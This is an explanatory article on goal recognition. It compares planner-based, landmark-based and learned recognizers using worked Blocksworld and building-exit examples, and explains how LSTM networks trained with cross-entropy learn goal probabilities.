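# Goal recognition as supervised learning: training recurrent networks to predict an agent's goal from what it is seen doing

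## What goal recognition is and what a recognizer is given

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) lists crime prevention, elderly care and traffic monitoring among its uses. Recognition mostly takes place before the agent has achieved its goal, so it involves predicting the agent's next moves (Vered, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022, *Advances in Goal, Plan and Activity Recognition*).

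Suppose a person walks into a building with three exits, which lead to the car park, the street and the station. A camera records the person's position every second. The record so far is the observation sequence, O. The exits are the candidate goals, and the one the person means to use is the true goal. The recognizer should return a goal distribution, written P(g | O), which gives the probability, given O, that each candidate goal g is the true goal. These probabilities add up to one. At the front door, each exit might get a third. Once the person has walked past the corridor to the street, the street's probability should fall and the other two should rise.

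Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, define a solution to the problem as a probability distribution over the candidate goals. Pereira and colleagues require only a set of one or more candidate goals that fit the observations. Both definitions assume that the true goal is on the list. If the person is heading for a fire escape that nobody listed, the three probabilities will still add up to one, so all of the probability will be assigned to wrong goals.

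Goal recognition is easy to confuse with activity recognition and plan recognition. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (Van-Horenbeke and Peer, 2021) defines activity recognition as labelling low-level data, typically noisy sensor readings, with what the agent is doing at that moment. In the building, that label would be "walking" or "climbing stairs". Goal recognition typically starts from an ordered sequence of such labels and infers the agent's goal. Plan recognition infers both the goal and the steps, past and future, by which the agent gets there, such as taking the back stairs to reach the car park.

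Whether something counts as a goal or an action depends on the level of description. In Van-Horenbeke and Peer's example, "go to bakery" is a goal if the observations are things like leaving the house, but an action if the question is whether somebody is getting bread. The term "plan recognition" has also come to cover the whole family of tasks, so much of the work under that name returns goals.

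### Blocksworld and the domain model

Much of the research uses Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a robot hand rearranges lettered blocks on a table. In planning, a *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "E is on A" or "R is on the table"; any fact not in the set counts as false. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which turn one state into another. For example, the hand can lift E off A only if E is on A, nothing is on top of E, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds E, and A is clear. Blocksworld has four kinds of action: picking a block up from the table, putting one down on the table, stacking one on another, and lifting one off another.

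A *domain model* describes the possible states and actions, including each action's preconditions, effects and costs. Researchers usually write it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Even a toy domain gets large quickly. In *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022) count 506 possible facts and 968 possible actions for a table with 22 blocks. Each state is a combination of those facts.

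A *planner* is a program that takes a domain model, a start state and a goal, and finds a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal. The *plan cost* of a goal is the lowest total cost of any plan that reaches it from a given state. Pereira and colleagues follow the usual convention that every action has a cost of 1, so plan cost is the length of the shortest plan.

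The running example shows how plan cost, measured here in actions, relates to goal recognition. Block E sits on A, block D sits on B, and blocks R and S stand alone on the table. The candidate goals are three towers, which spell RED, BED and SAD from top to bottom. The agent lifts D off B, puts D on the table, lifts E off A, stacks E on D, picks up R and stacks R on E. This takes six actions, and no shorter plan for RED exists. The shortest plan for BED also takes six actions, while SAD takes eight because the agent has to put E on the table to free A.

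After the agent's fourth action, E is on D. Finishing RED or BED would take two more actions. Finishing SAD would take six more, for a total of ten, but SAD could have been built in eight, so an agent building SAD would have wasted two actions. This is evidence against SAD if the agent does not usually waste actions.

### What the recognizer sees

Observations come in several forms. Chiari and colleagues use action names alone. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, study agents that walk across maps. They give some of their networks the agent's coordinates and others a picture of the map with the path drawn in. They also describe an earlier system that works from raw images of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Tesch and colleagues define an observation as whatever part of the current state the observer receives, in discrete symbols or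 continuous numbers, which covers most of these cases.

The difficulty of the problem depends on the form of the observations. The action name "stack E on D" reveals nothing about where R is, whereas a full state shows the whole table. Pereira and colleagues remark that recognizing goals with their method is much easier from states than from actions.

Which observations are missing matters more for interpreting the results. In truncated observations, the recognizer sees only the first part of the sequence. In observations with gaps, the experimenter has removed actions at random throughout. Papers describe both as, for example, "50% observed", although they are quite different problems.

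Suppose a recognizer is given only half of the six actions that build RED. Truncation leaves the first three: D comes off B, D goes on the table, E comes off A. An optimal plan for each of the three words can begin with these actions, so they do not favour any of the words. Random removal might instead leave "put D down, stack E on D, stack R on E", and the last of these nearly identifies the word as RED.

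In the benchmark collection behind much of the symbolic work, each action is kept with a probability equal to the stated percentage, according to *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026). At 30% observed, roughly three sequences in ten therefore contain the last action of the plan, which a truncated sequence never does. But gaps also cause difficulty, because the recognizer isn't told how many actions are missing between two that it sees, or how far along the agent is, and it may be unable to work out the current state. Neither gaps nor truncation is harder in every case.

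Maynard and colleagues cut off the observed path at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length because, they argue, an observer in real life has to predict while the agent is still moving. Chiari and colleagues instead leave gaps in the observations, and they list this among the differences between the two studies. An accuracy "at 50%" from one study should therefore not be compared with an accuracy "at 50%" from the other.

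The same percentage can also mean different amounts of evidence, because plans differ in length. In the Blocksworld problems of Pereira and colleagues, a full plan averages 14.5 actions, and observing 10% of it gives 1.8 actions. In their dock-worker robots domain, plans average about 52 actions, and 10% is nearly six. Some studies also add noise, which means observations that are not part of the agent's plan.

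### Reasoning from a model, or learning from examples

A symbolic recognizer infers the goal by reasoning over a domain model or a library of plans. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) describes the idea as planning in reverse, because a planner looks for actions that achieve a goal and a recognizer looks for a goal that explains the actions. This relies on what Maynard and colleagues call the principle of rationality, which is that people mostly choose efficient ways of getting what they want, given what they know. The earliest planner-based methods assumed least-cost behaviour. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) instead derives a probability distribution over goals from the difference in cost between complying with the observations and not complying with them, which allows for an agent that is only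 roughly rational. A recognizer of this kind needs a domain model, the start state, the candidate goals, the observations and a planner, but no examples of past behaviour. The model is the hardest of these to obtain. It often comes from a human expert, as *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues) notes, and errors in it can lead the recognizer to the wrong goal.

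A trained recognizer learns the mapping from observations to goals. Maynard and colleagues assume that some function takes every observation sequence to its true goal. This function is unknown, but the true goal is on record for some sequences. Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network to minimize its errors on those recorded pairs. The network is often an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one observation at a time and carries a summary forward. Such a network doesn't need the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. It also need not assume that the agent is sensible, because the examples will show habits such as taking the long way round to the car park.

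A learned recognizer instead needs many solved cases, which are action sequences whose true goal is known. GRNet, the network that Chiari and colleagues built, takes only action names as input and does not require the start state, but they trained it on 55,000 pairs for each domain. Few real settings offer that many solved cases. Chiari and colleagues generated theirs by running a planner on a domain model, and they acknowledge that the result is in effect a combination of the two approaches. A recognizer trained this way still depends on a domain model, but the model is used before training, where its errors are harder to see.

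### Accuracy and spread

Most papers on planning benchmarks define accuracy as the percentage of problems in which the true goal is *among* the goals the recognizer returns. A recognizer that always returned every candidate goal would score 100%, so these papers also report spread, the average number of goals returned.

The figures of Pereira and colleagues show how much accuracy a larger spread can buy. Their recognizer relies on landmarks, facts or actions that must occur in every plan that reaches a given goal. (E on D is a landmark for RED and BED, but not for SAD.) It scores each candidate goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already achieved, and returns the top scorer. The user can also set a margin, in which case it returns every goal that scores within that margin of the top. On Blocksworld problems with 20 candidate goals and 10% of the actions observed, they report:

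| Margin | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39.9% | 1.05 |
| 10 points | 59.2% | 4.62 |
| 20 points | 86.4% | 8.92 |

All three rows use the same evidence and scores, and differ only in how many goals the recognizer tends to return. One goal chosen at random from the 20 would be the true one 5% of the time, and nine would include it 45% of the time, so the first row is much further above chance than the last. If every returned set had the average size, picking one goal at random from the set would be right about 38% of the time in the first row and 10% in the last.

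Gusmão and colleagues add a precision measure that takes this into account. For each problem, precision is one divided by the number of returned goals if the true goal is among them, and zero otherwise. In their tests with 10% of the agent's actions observed, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for a landmark recognizer. But the language model returned 4.9 goals on average and had a precision of 27.6%, while the landmark recognizer returned 1.3 and had a precision of 39.4%. The language model is therefore better for a security team that can watch five doors, but the landmark recognizer is better for a guard working alone.

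Maynard and colleagues consider it "highly artificial" to count a tie as a success, so they accept only the single most probable goal, break ties at random, and apply the same rule to every method they test. Chiari and colleagues require GRNet to name one goal, but they give the landmark recognizer they compare it with credit whenever its returned set contains the true one. If anything, this understates GRNet's lead. The strict rule also has a drawback. After the first three actions of the RED plan, a recognizer that returns all three words has reported the evidence correctly, but the strict rule would force it to guess one.

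Papers define "accuracy" differently. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, treat each candidate goal as a separate yes-or-no question and count the share of correct answers. With 20 candidates, a recognizer that returns a single wrong goal still gets 18 answers right and scores 90%. On an older set of problems, they report 85% for a landmark recognizer given 10% of the observations, while Gusmão and colleagues found 44.8% for the same type of recognizer. The problems differ, but the definition alone could produce a gap of this size. The tests of Gusmão and colleagues had a spread of 1.3 and an average of 14.5 candidate goals, so their 44.8% would be about 90% if each candidate were counted separately.

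## Inferring goals with a planner, and the effect of a wrong model

For decades most symbolic recognizers relied on a plan library, a collection of the plans agents use for each goal. The recognizer looked for a plan that matched the observations and returned that plan's goal. Somebody had to write the library, and if an agent reached its goal in a way the writer hadn't thought of, the recognizer found no match. Combined goals were also a problem, because a library with one plan for buying bread and another for posting a letter does not show how people do both on one trip.

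Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a domain model and had a planner generate plans as needed. Their test keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with other actions in between. Ordinary planners don't take observations as input, so the method turns them into extra goals. Each observed action gets a copy that also switches on a marker, and the planner can use the copy only after the previous marker is on. The planner then finds an optimal plan for the goal alone and another for the goal plus all the markers. If the two plans have the same cost, the goal is kept. In one example, the candidate goals are towers that spell YEAR, YEAST and TRAY, and each takes 14 actions to build. Only TRAY can still be built in 14 actions when the plan must include the observations,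 so the method rejects the other two.

This approach covers the older one, because a program can translate a plan library into a domain model, as *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* shows. But the test only accepts or rejects goals, and it can reject an agent's true goal if the agent wastes a single step. In their 2010 paper, Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent that takes a slightly roundabout path across a grid with six possible destinations. The path fits no optimal plan for any of the six, so the 2009 test would reject them all.

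### From costs to probabilities

The 2010 method gives every candidate goal a probability instead. For each goal g, the planner solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan that contains the observations O in order, with cost c(g, O), and the cheapest plan that does not, with cost c(g, not O). The difference between them is

Δ(g, O) = c(g, O) − c(g, not O)

If Δ is positive, the observed behaviour is a detour for an agent pursuing g. If Δ is negative, such an agent would have had to go out of its way to behave differently. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of behaviour falls exponentially with its cost, so that O is exp(−βΔ) times as probable as not O. Since these two probabilities add up to one, the likelihood of the observations is

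P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(g, O)))

and Bayes' rule turns it into a goal distribution:

P(g | O) = α P(O | g) P(g)

Here P(g) is the prior, the probability of g before any observations, and α scales the results so that they add up to one.

After the agent building RED has taken its first four actions, E is on D. RED takes six actions if the plan includes these four in order and eight otherwise, because the agent then has to put E on the table and pick it up again later. Δ is therefore −2 for RED, and the same holds for BED. SAD takes ten actions with these four and eight otherwise, as before, so its Δ is +2. With β set to 1 and equal priors, the likelihoods are 0.881 for RED and BED and 0.119 for SAD, which gives RED and BED a probability of 47% each and SAD 6%.

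The comparison with plans that avoid the observations also reveals evidence that the 2009 test misses. After the first three actions, all three words pass that test, because each has a shortest plan that begins with those actions. But every shortest plan for RED or BED begins this way, whereas the agent could build SAD in the same number of actions by moving E before D. The three actions are therefore some evidence against SAD, and the 2010 formula gives it a probability of 22%, compared with 39% each for RED and BED.

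The rationality parameter β sets how strongly a wasted action counts against a goal. After the fourth action, the probability of SAD would be 23% with β at 0.25 and about 0.1% with β at 3. A high value suits an agent that rarely wastes effort. The user has to choose β, and most experiments in this literature set it to 1.

The formula compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans there are of each kind. Suppose a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations. An agent choosing among them at random would produce those observations a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a likelihood of one half. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and regard it as a reasonable approximation when better plans are much more likely than worse ones. They also assume that actions have predictable effects and that the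 observer knows the start state completely.

Speed was the more practical difficulty. The Blocksworld problems had 20 candidate words, so each recognition problem meant solving 40 planning problems. With half of the actions observed, a planner that guarantees optimal plans took about 24 minutes per problem, and the true goal was always among the top-ranked goals. A fast planner that stopped at its first plan took 53 seconds, but the true goal was top-ranked only 54% of the time. A planner that kept improving its plans for up to four minutes matched the optimal planner's accuracy. Hardware is faster now than in 2010, but the number of planning problems still grows with the number of candidate goals, and the recognizer has to solve them again whenever a new observation arrives.

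### Counting landmarks instead of planning

Landmark recognizers avoid nearly all of this work. Pereira and colleagues use an algorithm that finds landmarks by reasoning backwards from the goal. If every action that produces a needed fact shares a precondition, that precondition might be a landmark. To check, the algorithm removes the actions that achieve it and tests whether a simplified problem, in which actions never undo anything, still has a solution. If it doesn't, the precondition is a landmark. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, so the algorithm finds only some of them. It runs once for each recognition problem, and new observations then require only counting landmarks.

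A landmark counts as achieved if it holds at the start or appears in the preconditions or effects of an observed action. Any landmarks that must come before it also count as achieved, which helps when the observations have gaps. If an agent can reach C only by way of A and B, seeing it at C means all three count as achieved.

To compute the first score, goal completion, the recognizer finds the share of landmarks achieved for each part of a goal, then averages the shares. RED has four parts: R is clear, R is on E, E is on D, and D is on the table. Suppose the observations include only the agent lifting E off A and stacking it on D. The shares for RED are then 1/1, 1/3, 3/3 and 1/3, which average 0.67. BED scores 0.54 and SAD 0.58.

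The second score gives more weight to landmarks that fewer candidate goals share. A landmark's weight is one divided by the number of candidate goals that have it. "E is on D" has a weight of 1/2 because RED and BED share it, and "D is on the table" has a weight of 1/3 because all three goals share it. A goal's score is the total weight of its achieved landmarks divided by the total weight of all its landmarks. RED now gets 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42, so RED has a clearer lead.

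Both scores place SAD slightly above BED, even though an agent building SAD has no reason to put E on D. With β = 1, the planner-based formula gives BED 47% and SAD 6% for the same two observations. Part of SAD's landmark score comes from facts that were already true before the agent moved, such as S being clear on the table. Goal completion can never fall as observations come in, because Pereira and colleagues count what the agent has achieved and subtract nothing for steps in the wrong direction. A wasted action is therefore much weaker evidence against a goal in these scores than in a comparison of plan costs.

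The scores also do not use prior probabilities. Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal gets the top score, possibly in a tie, when the observations cover the complete plan without noise and no candidate goal is part of another. They found their recognizers much faster than planner-based ones and often at least as accurate, though Maynard and colleagues describe such methods as less accurate approximations. The two approaches can be combined by using landmarks to eliminate unlikely candidates, which leaves fewer goals for the planner.

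### A shortcut for navigation

A simpler way to save time works when the agent is moving across a map. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, first replace the optimal path that avoids the observations with the optimal path overall. They prove that this changes nothing unless every optimal path to a goal passes through the observed positions, which never happened in their randomly generated problems. On maps of connected rooms, it made recognition four to twelve times as fast.

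Their second step removes most of the observations. Let s be the start and n the position where the observer last saw the agent. The cheapest path through all the observed positions consists of the stretch from s to n and the stretch from n to the goal. The cost of the first stretch is the same for every goal, so leaving it out cannot change which goal comes first. What remains is

Δ = c(n, g) − c(s, g)

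An ordinary route planner can calculate both costs before anyone walks in. Masters and Sardina suggest that an airport could prepare a map of the places where a particular gate becomes the most likely destination, and start tracking people only when they reach one.

The shortcut preserves the ranking of the goals but not their probabilities, as this example shows. A building has two exits, A and B. A person enters at S and takes four steps to n. Exit A is 10 steps from S and 8 from n. The direct door to exit B is locked, so reaching B requires a detour that is 14 steps from S and 10 from n. With β = 1 and equal priors, P(g | O) is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(Δ)). The lower half of the table shows the same walk for a recognizer whose map wrongly shows the door as open.

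| Map | Exit | Cost from S | Cost from n | Δ | 1/(1 + exp(Δ)) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.473 |
| Correct | B | 14 | 10 | −4 | 0.982 | 0.527 |
| Door wrongly open | A | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Door wrongly open | B | 8 | 10 | +2 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

With the correct map, exit B ranks first, but only narrowly. This seems too cautious, since all four steps were on a shortest route to B, while somebody heading for A would have wasted two of them. The margin is small because the calculation leaves out the four steps already walked, which makes both differences negative. The curve 1/(1 + exp(Δ)) is nearly flat there, so the likelihoods are almost equal. Masters and Sardina noticed this effect and recommend adding a constant to every Δ. Adding back the four steps gives differences of 2 for A and 0 for B, and raises B's probability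 to 0.807.

### How a wrong model misleads the recognizer

When the map wrongly shows the door as open, the recognizer assigns a probability of 88% to the wrong exit, A, even though its calculations and observations are correct. Only one number in the table has changed, the length of the route from S to B, which the recognizer could have stored before the person arrived. The person knows the door is locked and takes the only route to B, but on the wrong map this looks like walking away from B. Adding back the four steps improved the answer on the correct map, but here it raises the probability of exit A to 98%.

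The recognizer can be misled in the same way as by the missing locked door if the model is wrong about how much effort a route takes. If the map counts every metre equally, a traveller who takes a suitcase round to the lift seems to be wasting steps, so the recognizer lowers the probability of the destinations the lift leads to. This error is harder to spot than a missing obstacle because every route on the map exists.

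An error in the modeled effects of an action can eliminate a goal completely. Suppose the Blocksworld model omits the fact that lifting E off A leaves A clear. In that model the hand can never pick A up, so the planner finds no plan for SAD, and the recognizer has to drop SAD whatever the agent does. Landmark recognizers take their landmarks from the same model, so they are exposed to the same mistake.

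A recognizer can also have a wrong model of the agent, even when its map of the building is accurate. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, give the example of a walker who sets off in one direction and then loops round towards a destination, G1. The full path makes G1 a likely goal, but the navigation shortcut uses only the two ends of the path and ranks two other destinations above G1. According to Duhamel and colleagues, two formulas that use the whole path produce the same ranking, because they too reduce it to a pair of costs for each goal. The walker might have changed plans, or might dislike the shortest route.

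There is also some evidence that efficiency is a poor predictor of how easily people can infer a goal from behaviour. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments in which people often recognized the goal of inefficient movements quickly and the goal of optimal movements more slowly. This may be because the shortest path to one place can also be the shortest path past several others, while an exaggerated swerve to the left rules out everything on the right.

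Finally, the list of candidate goals can be wrong. If it omits the true goal, the method cannot infer that goal, even with a perfect map.

*Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* uses the video game Minecraft to compare a planner-based recognizer called PANDA with AToM, a system from research on how people understand one another's minds. With perfect knowledge of the agent, PANDA was slightly better. As the researchers took knowledge away, PANDA's accuracy dropped, while AToM's stayed close to its maximum. This test only removed true knowledge. Adding a false fact, as in the open door example, could well be worse, because a recognizer with too little information might at least leave several goals tied.

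### The case for learning, and the symbolic replies

Maynard and colleagues argue that intentions are hard to express in a model, and that experts who try often produce a domain description that is "biased or utterly inaccurate". Duhamel and colleagues develop this argument a year later. A symbolic recognizer uses a fixed rule to turn costs into probabilities, so errors in the costs carry over into its answer. A network that learns the rule from examples can learn how far to trust the costs and how efficient the agents are. They call such a learned procedure "unbiased", and they test the idea with deliberately corrupted maps.

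The two-exit example supports their claim about fixed rules. A network trained on people who left the building while the door was locked would learn to associate the detour with exit B, without being told why people took it. But "unbiased" is too strong. If the training examples came from a month when the door was open, the network would learn to associate the detour with other destinations and make much the same mistake as a planner with the wrong map. The argument shows that data can correct a wrong model if the data are right, but not that they will be right.

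Symbolic methods can respond by allowing for irrational agents. The rationality parameter already does this to some extent. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) also measures how inefficient the agent's behaviour has been so far and lowers the recognizer's confidence to match. This would help with the wrong map, on which the person appears to behave strangely. But with β at 0.25, the wrong map still puts exit A ahead, by 62% to 38%, and no positive β can reverse the order, because when the priors are equal the goal with the lowest Δ always comes first. A recognizer of this kind might become less confident in a wrong answer, which is useful, but it has no way to find the right one.

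Another reply is to consider several plans for each goal. Duhamel and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea that generates many of the best plans for a goal, including some that are not optimal, and scores them partly by how well they fit the observations. The detour to exit B also exists on the wrong map, as a suboptimal route, so a long enough list of plans would include it. Because it would fit the observed steps perfectly, the method could still recognise B as the goal. The drawback is computing time, since the method needs about 1,000 plans to get results comparable to those of the 2010 method, according to Maynard and colleagues.

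The reply that I find hardest to dismiss is that people can inspect a model and correct it.

Someone who doubts the answer in the two-exit example can look up the four costs, see that the lowest-cost route from S to B runs through a door, and check whether the door opens. Correcting the map then corrects the ranking, without any new examples. Maynard and colleagues concede that symbolic recognizers can explain their inferences, while extracting an explanation from a neural network remains difficult. However, this helps only if someone doubts the answer in the first place, and they have little reason to doubt an answer of 88%.

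People who write a domain model can also mark the parts they are unsure of. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) adapts the landmark scores to such models by counting definite landmarks, possible ones, and ones that the extraction had overlooked. This deals with gaps the modeller knows about, but in the open door example, whoever drew the map was sure it was correct.

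### Hierarchical models in 2026

Symbolic work continues with *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which uses hierarchical task networks. These models describe how a large task breaks down into smaller ones. Making soup, for example, might consist of picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. The networks bring back some of the structure of the old plan libraries, but a planner still works out the individual plans.

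By their account, the only earlier recognizer for these models either accepted or rejected each goal. A single omission in the model could make it reject a goal, whatever the other evidence. For example, if a cook picked up an onion, chopped it and then picked up a plate, the recognizer rejected soup if the model's description of soup-making had no step involving plates.

Zhang and colleagues calculate a probability for each goal instead. They assume that the agent chooses how to break the task down, preferring lower-cost ways, then orders the steps, and that the observer sees some of the result. Adding up every possibility would take too long, so they compare the most probable plan that fits the observations with the most probable plan overall, using an ordinary minimum-cost planner to approximate both. This is essentially the 2010 idea, with two planner calls for each goal. To save time,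 they do this for only five candidates per problem.

They tested the method on a kitchen domain with more than 1,000 possible meals. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal ranked first when the recognizer received every action up to a given point.

| Share of the plan seen | Earlier recognizer | New method | True goal among the five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 22.3% |
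| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 100.0% |

The new method is better early on, when recognition is most useful, and worse later. At 20%, the main obstacle is that the shortlist leaves out the true goal in more than three quarters of the problems, so no ranking of the five could have done well. At 80%, the shortlist always contains the true goal, so the errors come from the ranking.

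The method should also handle the cook's plate if its planner can insert actions from outside the hierarchy. The plate would then count as an extra action that makes soup less probable without ruling it out. Zhang and colleagues report that existing planners can insert such actions only under restrictions. A planner that cannot insert the plate finds no soup plan that includes it, so the recognizer again leaves soup out of the possible goals.

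## Training a recurrent network on pairs of observations and goals

Suppose the building with exits A and B keeps records. A camera logs each visitor's position after every step, and a sensor logs which exit the visitor uses. In one record, a person takes four steps from the entrance S to the point n, walks on, and leaves by exit B. Cut off after the fourth step, the record becomes a training pair:

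O = (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1); true goal = B

The numbers are coordinates, counted in steps from S. A training set consists of many such pairs. Duhamel and colleagues describe the task as finding parameters that make the network's output approximate P(g | O), the probability of each goal g given the observations O.

### Turning observations into numbers

Unlike coordinates, action names must be converted to numbers before they can go into a network. The simplest encoding is a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every possible action, in which the observed action has a 1 and all the others have a 0. The list has 968 entries in Blocksworld with 22 blocks, and Chiari and colleagues count 33,225 actions in Satellite, a benchmark domain about scheduling satellites. One-hot vectors also make every pair of actions equally different, although "pick up E" has more in common with "stack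 E on D" than with "put S down".

An embedding replaces the long list with a short one, giving each action its own row of, say, 20 numbers in a table. The numbers start out random and are adjusted in training along with the rest of the network, so actions that point to the same goals can end up with similar rows. The embedding also reduces the number of weights. An LSTM with 200 units needs 774,400 weights to read one-hot vectors with 968 entries, but only 16,000 to read 20 numbers, plus 19,360 for the table. GRNet does no worse in domains with tens of thousands of actions than in Blocksworld, and Chiari and colleagues think the embedding is probably why.

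An action can also have several embeddings, one for each of its properties. In 2017, *Deep LSTM-Based Goal Recognition Models for Open-World Digital Games*, by Min, Mott and colleagues, represented each property of a player's action, such as its type and location, with 20 numbers and joined these into one vector. What the network learns about a location from people talking there can then help it predict the goal of somebody who picks up an object in the same place.

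### What the LSTM does at each step

The LSTM reads the four positions one at a time. At step t it receives the new observation xₜ and two vectors from the step before: the cell state cₜ₋₁, which serves as its memory, and the output hₜ₋₁. With 200 units, each of these vectors holds 200 numbers, all zero at the start. The update consists of six equations:

| Quantity | Equation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
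| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f) | sets how much of each old cell value to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i) | sets how much new content to let in |
| Candidate | ĉₜ = tanh(W_c [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_c) | proposes the new content |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ * cₜ₋₁ + iₜ * ĉₜ | combines old and new |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o) | sets how much of the cell to pass on |
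| Output | hₜ = oₜ * tanh(cₜ) | goes to the next step and the next layer |

The square brackets join two vectors into one, and the star multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A gate uses σ to set how much of each entry passes through. The matrices W and the vectors b are the parameters, which are the same at every step.

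Suppose a unit's cell value is 0.80 after the third step, and at the fourth step its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate 0.5 and its candidate −0.4. Its new cell value is 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the output gate is 0.6, the unit outputs 0.6 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.29. Nobody decides in advance what the unit tracks. It could be something like how far the person has moved from the entrance, but most units can't be described so neatly.

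The candidate, the output gate and the two gates that feed the cell each have a 200 × 202 matrix and 200 biases, because the joined vector contains 200 outputs and 2 coordinates. That is 40,600 parameters each and 162,400 in all. Maynard and colleagues used an LSTM of this size for their maps. The count excludes "peepholes", which are extra connections from the cell to the gates. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, include them in their standard version, but some studies omit them.

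The LSTM's cell state is meant to carry information over many steps. In a simple recurrent network, the whole memory passes through a matrix and a squashing function at every step, so the influence of early observations tends to fade. An old value in the cell state is only multiplied by the forget gate at each step. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 60% of the value remains after fifty steps, but at 0.9 only about 0.5% does.

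The starting values therefore matter. If all the biases begin at zero, the forget gates begin near 0.5, and a value shrinks to 0.1% of its size in ten steps. With a forget bias of 1, they begin near 0.73 and about 4% is left. According to *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018), earlier experiments had shown that a forget bias of 1 was enough to make the LSTM as good as the best alternatives. The original LSTM had no forget gate, and its developers added one later so that the network could clear its memory. Greff and colleagues compared the standard design with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate was one of the two most critical components.

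### From scores to a loss, and back again

After the fourth step, an output layer turns the 200 numbers in h₄ into one score for each goal, using a weight for every number and a bias. With the five destinations on Maynard and colleagues' maps this takes 1,005 parameters, and with two exits it would take 402. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(g) = exp(z(g)) / Σ exp(z(k)), where the sum runs over all candidate goals k

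Suppose the untrained network gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.6. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true goal. In this record the person left by B, so the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If the person had left by A, the loss would have been 0.91.

To train the network, the program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It starts with the scores. The rate at which the loss changes with a goal's score is the goal's predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the true goal. In this example the rates are −0.40 for B and +0.40 for A, so raising B's score and lowering A's would reduce the loss. The program uses the chain rule of calculus to work back from these two numbers through the output layer and then through steps four, three, two and one. All four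 steps use the same weights, so it adds up their contributions. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Maynard and colleagues used Adam, a common method that adapts the size of the move for each parameter, and trained for 15 epochs, or passes through the training set.

### Why the ideal output is a frequency

Suppose that 100 recorded walks began with these same four steps, and 70 ended at B and 30 at A. The network receives the same input each time, so it must give B the same probability p in all 100 cases. Each walk to B raises B's score by 1 − p, and each walk to A lowers it by p. These changes cancel when 70(1 − p) = 30p, which means p = 0.70.

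The table shows the average loss over the 100 walks for several values of p, including the answers the planner-based formula gave in the previous section.

| Probability given to B | Where it comes from | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.119 | planner, door wrongly open | 1.528 |
| 0.527 | planner, correct map | 0.673 |
| 0.70 | share of recorded walks | 0.611 |
| 0.807 | planner, correct map, four steps added back | 0.644 |
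| 0.99 | near certainty | 1.389 |

The same holds for any number of goals. Let q(g) be the share of walks beginning with O that ended at g. The average loss is −Σ q(g) ln p(g). If p equals q, this becomes −Σ q(g) ln q(g), so the cost of using some other p is

Σ q(g) ln(q(g) / p(g))

Because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1, this extra loss is at least Σ q(g) − Σ p(g). Both sums are one, so the extra loss can't be negative, and it is zero only when p equals q for every goal. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on robots that check their own actions, gives the same proof and applies it to each input separately. A network flexible enough to output any distribution for any O would therefore minimize its expected loss by outputting, for every O, the frequency with which each goal accompanies that O in the population the records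 come from.

For the two exits, the ideal answer is 0.70 for B, which does not depend on a map. People may have taken the detour because of the locked door or because there is a café on the way, and the frequency reflects both. It also reflects how popular each exit is in general. The planner-based formula represents this popularity separately as the prior P(g), which the user can change if visitors' habits change, whereas the network combines it with the other influences.

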